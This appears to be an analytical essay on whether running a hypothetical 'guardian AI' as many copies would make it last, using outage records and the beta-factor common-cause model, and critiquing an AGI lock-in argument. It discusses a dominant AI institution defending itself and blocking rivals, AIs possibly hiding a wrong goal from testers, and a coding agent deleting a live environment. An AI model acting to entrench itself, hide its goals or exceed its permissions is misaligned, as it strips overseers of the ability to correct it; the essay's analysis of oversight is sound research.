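Whether a fault hits replicas separately depends on where the operator puts them. A power failure takes down both servers if they share a room, but only one if they are in different cities. Operators can therefore make redundancy protect against more faults by giving replicas separate power, buildings, software or staff. The replicas still need something to keep their data consistent and direct users to a working copy. Donnellan and colleagues warn that spreading work over several sites makes this harder and may add unforeseen weaknesses. The race condition that emptied AWS's address record was one such weakness.

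## What this implies for a guardian AI run as many copies

A guardian AI is a hypothetical advanced AI with the lasting task of protecting humanity from catastrophe. (It is unrelated to GUARDIAN, Tandem's operating system.) To last thousands or millions of years, it would presumably need many copies, so that a working copy could take over from a broken one. The outage record of fault-tolerant computers gives some indication of how well this would protect it.

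The wish for a guardian AI starts from the worry that technology could devastate civilisation. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers whether this becomes almost certain once technology reaches some level. For example, cheap biology tools might let anybody with basic training kill millions. Proica (2024), in *The necessity of "Guardian AI" and two conditions for its achievement*, concludes that only a superintelligent AI could prevent every such catastrophe. It would predict threats, prepare defences and monitor the whole world indefinitely. That would require worldwide authority, and Proica admits that granting the AI such authority could mean permanently losing control of it.

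*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own existence. A friendly superintelligent machine could be one. It might only guarantee security and stay almost invisible in daily life, and it might be "perpetually stable".

### The argument that copies could last

Neither proposal explains in any detail how a machine would keep the same purpose for so long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the fullest attempt in *AGI and Lock-in*, which discusses institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps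 trillions. One of their examples is enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction, which would make the institution a kind of guardian.

Their claim is about what would be feasible. They do not predict that anyone will build such an institution, and they warn that one with bad values could be an existential catastrophe. The argument has five steps:

1. The founders store the goal in one or more AI minds, which can judge situations that a written rule did not foresee.
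2. Error correction protects these minds from small hardware faults. The system repeats each piece of data or calculation and uses the most common result.
3. Copies at many sites protect against earthquakes and fires. When one is lost, the institution replaces it from another.
4. To stop the AIs' goals from drifting as they learn, the institution restarts them from their original state, has them check each other and takes majority votes.
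5. Because the institution is far stronger than anyone else, it can stop outsiders from destroying it.

The second step takes little extra hardware. Adding a fixed amount of hardware divides the error rate by a fixed factor, so the redundancy needed for each operation grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. A calculation of 10^18 steps needs about one and a half times as much redundancy per step as one of 10^12. Finnveden and colleagues cite von Neumann for this, whose bundles of wires used the same principle.

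The third step looks just as strong. Finnveden and colleagues link to a calculation in which five sites each hold a copy of the data, each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its copy on any day, and staff replace a lost copy within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day is 0.001^5, or one in 10^15. A billion years has about 3.65 × 10^11 days, so the data have a 99.96% chance of surviving that long.

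Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about storing goals and defending against outsiders. They are less certain about alignment and drift, and they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met an alien civilisation.

### What they write about shared failures

The 99.96% figure depends on the five sites failing independently, as Gray's calculation for mirrored discs did. If an event that destroys all five copies at once happened on average once in a million years, it would almost certainly happen during the billion years. For the 99.96% to hold, such events would have to happen less than about once in three trillion years.

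Finnveden and colleagues know that error correction needs errors to be independent. They think this is a fair assumption for small hardware errors but not for larger events, such as a meteor that hits a computer and damages all its data together, so they want copies in many places. They also claim only that voting removes "effectively random" drift, and they expect to find some inputs in testing on which the AIs systematically behave badly.

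So they do consider common causes, but their list of what could still destroy an institution with many copies is weaker. It contains only worldwide catastrophes and intelligent action. The risk from natural catastrophes does look small. They cite an estimate that natural disasters have a one in 10,000 chance of ending or permanently crippling civilisation this century, or one in a million a year, and an AI that needs no harvests should be harder to destroy than people are.

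The cloud outages fit the list badly. Google's blank policy stopped Service Control in every region, though there was no outside catastrophe and nobody meant any harm. Defences against enemies would not have prevented the outage, even though it could be called intelligent action because a person or a program made the change.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI aligned with the institution would be exceptionally unlikely to destabilise it, because it would never try to. They acknowledge in a footnote that it could still do so by accident. Nearly all the outages in the outage studies were accidental. Administrators caused 42% of Tandem's outages, even though they presumably wanted to keep the machines running.

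### The beta-factor model

Nuclear plant designers faced this problem long ago, because a reactor's backup pumps and valves can fail together. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen say the nuclear industry led the work on models for calculating the effect of common causes. They trace the first guideline on such models to a 1975 reactor safety study.

The simplest of these methods is the beta-factor model. Let q be the chance that one copy fails in a year, and β (beta) the share of those failures that come from a cause common to all the copies. The rest are independent. The chance that all n copies fail in the same year is then about:

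```
((1 − β) × q)^n + β × q
```

The first term is the chance that every copy fails from its own separate cause, and it shrinks rapidly as n grows. The second term is the chance of a shared failure, which does not depend on n.

*The Beta Factor Method*, a guide from the reliability software maker ReliaSoft, gives an example with two redundant discs. Each disc fails at a rate of 0.017 a year, and the results can be reproduced with a β (the share of failures that come from a common cause) of 8%. The chance of losing both discs within a year is 0.0016, and the common cause accounts for about 85% of that. Ignoring the common cause would give a chance of 0.0003.

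Suppose each copy of a guardian AI has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and 5% of failures are common to all copies. Both numbers are illustrative, because no guardian AI exists whose failure rate could be measured.

| Copies | All fail in a year, no shared causes | All fail in a year, β = 5% | Survives a century, β = 5% | Survives 10,000 years, β = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 37% | practically 0% |
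| 2 | 0.01% | 0.059% | 94% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.050% | 95% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 10^-18 % | 0.050% | 95% | 0.7% |

In this model, a second copy cuts the risk of failure by a factor of 17, to 0.059%. A third cuts it to 0.050%, and further copies make almost no difference. With a β of 5%, ten copies will probably not last 2,000 years, though they would outlast the Sun many times over if all causes of failure were independent.

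A 95% chance of lasting a million years requires a yearly risk of failure of no more than about one in 20 million. If q stays at 1%, the fraction of failures that are shared, β, can be at most about one in 200,000. Nothing in the outage record comes close. In Lee and Iyer's model of a Tandem machine, 16.5% of software failures stopped both processors of a pair, and Tandem's processors shared less than most replicas do. If β were 16.5%, many copies would fail together about once in 600 years.

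The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause hits every copy, when a real one may affect only some. Engineers have more elaborate versions that allow for this. The model also counts two copies as lost together if they fail in the same year, even if someone repairs the first before the second fails. Quick repair would reduce the first term, which is already tiny, but would not change the second term.

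The best reply to the table is that the yearly risk need not stay constant. Finnveden and colleagues expect the institution to learn from every mistake it notices and to invest gradually in its stability. If the 0.05% fell by just 1% of its value every year, all future risks would add up to 0.05% / 1%, or 5%, and the guardian would have a 95% chance of lasting for ever. This works only if the improvement never stops and the guardian can learn about shared failures without suffering one. Tandem and Google could learn from their outages because they survived them, whereas a guardian would have to learn from near misses, tests and the failures of a few copies.

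### What the copies would have in common

An estimate of β is only as good as the list of shared causes it is based on. Most of the possible shared causes of failure for a guardian have precedents in ordinary systems.

| What the copies share | What happened in an existing system | What could happen to a guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Code or weights | All 114 of AT&T's switches had the flaw that crashed its network | Every copy misjudges the same unusual situation |
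| Goals and training | Several of Knight and Leveson's students overlooked the same special case | Every copy learns the same slightly wrong goal |
| Updates | Google's blank policy reached all regions within seconds | One bad update alters every copy |
| Whoever may change them | Wide permissions let Amazon's coding agent delete a live environment | One mistaken or hostile party rewrites every copy |
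| Repair | Facebook's clients kept their database overloaded by trying to correct a valid setting | A faulty check "repairs" healthy copies with a bad version |

Distance doesn't protect against any of these. A guardian with copies on ten planets would survive an asteroid strike, but if all ten ran the same weights, they would all make the same misjudgement. Gray's remote replica had the same limitation.

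A mistake in training is worse than a bug that stops the machine, because error correction preserves it. If developers meant to train an AI to protect people and it learned to protect them only from physical injury, every exactly copied version would have that same narrow goal. Restarting the AI from its original state removes whatever went wrong since then, just as Tandem's restarts cleared a bad state, but it also restores any error in the original.

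Some of the checks Finnveden and colleagues propose have this weakness. To detect drift, they suggest that less-informed versions of an AI supervise more-informed versions of the same AI. A less-informed version can recognise that its successor has abandoned a rule both once held, but it is a poor judge of whether the rule was right, since the two share the same blind spots.

A mistaken argument could also spread through the copies. Suppose one copy works out a subtle but mistaken argument that people are safest if nobody is allowed to travel. Other copies with the same weights will probably find it convincing too, so discussing it may only spread the mistake. Finnveden and colleagues propose presenting the arguments to different copies in different orders and checking whether their conclusions differ. This should catch a conclusion that depends on the order, but not one that persuades every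 copy whatever the order. They add that an institution could avoid inputs that cause trouble, but it would first have to recognise them.

They are more worried about hacking, which they name as their main uncertainty about how much control the institution would need. A highly centralised world might be open to attacks with worldwide effects that a decentralised one would survive. An attacker looks for the component that all the copies share, whereas a random fault hits it only by chance, so a β estimated from accidents is too low for attacks.

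### Freezing the guardian or correcting it

If updates and the people who make them are common causes, the simplest defence is to allow no updates. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could block any reasoning that might change its values, which would halt progress in philosophy. It could also halt technological progress, so that it never met a situation its original values did not cover. They are especially confident that a civilisation could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so even if it stagnated completely.

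A frozen guardian is the most extreme case of Gray's dilemma over change. It can't receive a bad update, but nobody can repair a fault it already had when it was frozen. A customer who put off Tandem's fixes could still install them after the first outage.

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that the goal is wrong at the start. A frozen guardian keeps the wrong goal for ever. One that stays open to correction gets the goal put right, but each year there is a 0.01% chance that somebody uses the same access to ruin it:

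```
chance of a right goal     frozen     open to correction
after 100 years             90%       0.9999^100      = 99%
after 1,000 years           90%       0.9999^1,000    = 90%
after 10,000 years          90%       0.9999^10,000   = 37%
```

With these invented inputs, it is better to leave the guardian open to correction for about the first thousand years and then freeze it. If people would notice only half of the wrong goals, the change comes after about 540 years. The frozen column leaves out every other danger, including a security hole that nobody is allowed to close. Still, starting open and freezing later should be better for most plausible numbers, because correction is worth most early on and the risk of keeping access open builds up every year.

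That favours starting with a guardian that people can change and making it harder to change as confidence grows. Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar path, in which a society becomes stable in stages and settles its values along the way, perhaps over hundreds of years. They also suggest an institution that resists all changes except those made through a few endorsed channels, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

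An endorsed channel still reaches every copy, so it needs the protections that cloud providers have learned to use, such as staged rollout and keeping several old versions. These protections may work less well for a guardian, because a change to a goal might look harmless for decades, until a situation arises where the old and new goals require different actions.

### Where a guardian could do better than a cloud service

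People repaired nearly all the outages in these studies, most of them within hours, and the table of copies ignores this completely. It treats the failure of all copies as the end of the guardian. Suppose instead that all the copies stop at once every 2,000 years and that someone restarts them after 12 hours:

```
availability = 2,000 years / (2,000 years + 12 hours) ≈ 99.99993%
```

That is far better than anything Kuhn or Gray recorded. The same shared failures that leave the guardian less than a 1% chance of lasting 10,000 years would be a minor nuisance if somebody could always restart it and no catastrophe struck in those 12 hours. So the case against relying on copies is strong only for failures that nobody can reverse.

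A guardian would also have advantages over cloud companies. Many of the changes that cause their outages come from growth, new features and competition. A guardian with a fixed task and no competitors could make far fewer changes and test each one for years on a single copy. New weapons might force it to hurry, though, as attackers force Cloudflare to. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant institution could take very inefficient precautions, such as spending a lot of time and money to understand how one AI works.

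A guardian AI might also verify itself better than any company can verify its staff. Testers could put copies of it through thousands of simulated situations, including tempting or stressful ones. Better tools for reading an AI's internal workings might reveal a hidden goal directly. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for this could develop highly transparent AGI, though with significant uncertainty. Gray had no comparable way to test or inspect human operators.

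The guardian could also be made more diverse by building it from several AIs with different designs and training data, developed by separate teams. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that this would reduce β, but not to zero. A guardian would presumably have the resources for many more versions than a railway or an aircraft manufacturer.

Diversity is harder to use with goals than with calculations, though. Two correct programs for the same calculation should agree, so a disagreement reveals a fault. Two AIs with different training may disagree because one has a fault, or because each interprets "protect humanity" in its own reasonable way. Finnveden and colleagues worry that AIs with slightly different values could end up in conflict, and they lean towards a central interpretation for the others to follow. That creates a single point of failure. They would have several interpreters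 settle their differences before anyone acts, which seems sensible, but any mistake the interpreters agree on would still reach every copy.

Finally, AI operators might make fewer mistakes than people. They don't get tired, and they could follow a long procedure exactly. But the outages involving Amazon's coding agent and Google's upgrade script are a reason for caution.

### A wrong goal and nobody outside

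The analogy also makes a guardian look safer than it would be, because an outage is easy to notice. Calls fail, customers complain, and the operator knows that something is wrong before anyone knows the cause. A guardian with a slightly wrong goal would keep running and report that all was well, so no failover would start.

Finnveden and colleagues expect events that damage many copies to be noticeable, because they have a visible cause or make the system malfunction at once. That fits earthquakes and most crashes, but it fits faults in software and settings less well, as Online's lost postings and Claude's degraded answers showed. In both cases people at least knew what a good result looked like. It would be much harder to notice that a guardian had become, say, a little too willing to restrict people's freedom for the sake of safety, because people disagree about where the limit should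 be.

Comparing copies may not reveal the error either. If all the copies learned the same wrong goal, they will agree, much as different language models often give the same wrong answer, and their agreement will look like good evidence that nothing is wrong. Unlike a faulty disc or telephone switch, an AI with a wrong goal might also have a reason to hide it from its testers.

No one could show from experience that the risk is low enough, either. An observer would need about 60 million years without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below one in 20 million. Running many copies would not shorten the wait, because copies that fail together count as one system. Butler and Finelli made the same kind of objection about life-critical software. Confidence in a guardian would have to come from understanding how it works, and the case for that understanding would depend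 on assumptions about shared errors.

The last difference is that the commercial systems had people outside them who could respond to a failure. AT&T's engineers were not part of the network that crashed, and Google's staff could still reason about the problem when Service Control could not run. Customers also had other providers. Bostrom describes similar protection among countries. A state with a ruinous system may lose out to its competitors, its people may emigrate, and reformers may copy what works elsewhere. A bad singleton would have none of these protections, a risk Bostrom describes as having all the eggs in one basket. He suggests that a good singleton might reduce the risk by keeping different societies within it.

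To remain dominant, the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would prevent others from building a competitor of similar strength or settling space beyond its reach. These precautions are sensible for stability, but they also leave nobody outside the institution who could step in if its goal turned out to be wrong. The institution could still let the population change it by voting, as Finnveden and colleagues note, but this works only as long as the AIs continue to respect the result.

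The obvious remedy is to keep an independent group of people who can stop or repair the guardian, but this brings back part of the original danger. A group that can correct every copy against the guardian's will can also corrupt every copy, by mistake or on purpose. Requiring several groups to agree makes misuse less likely but slows correction. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly a wrong goal does irreversible harm, and the outage studies provide no evidence on that.
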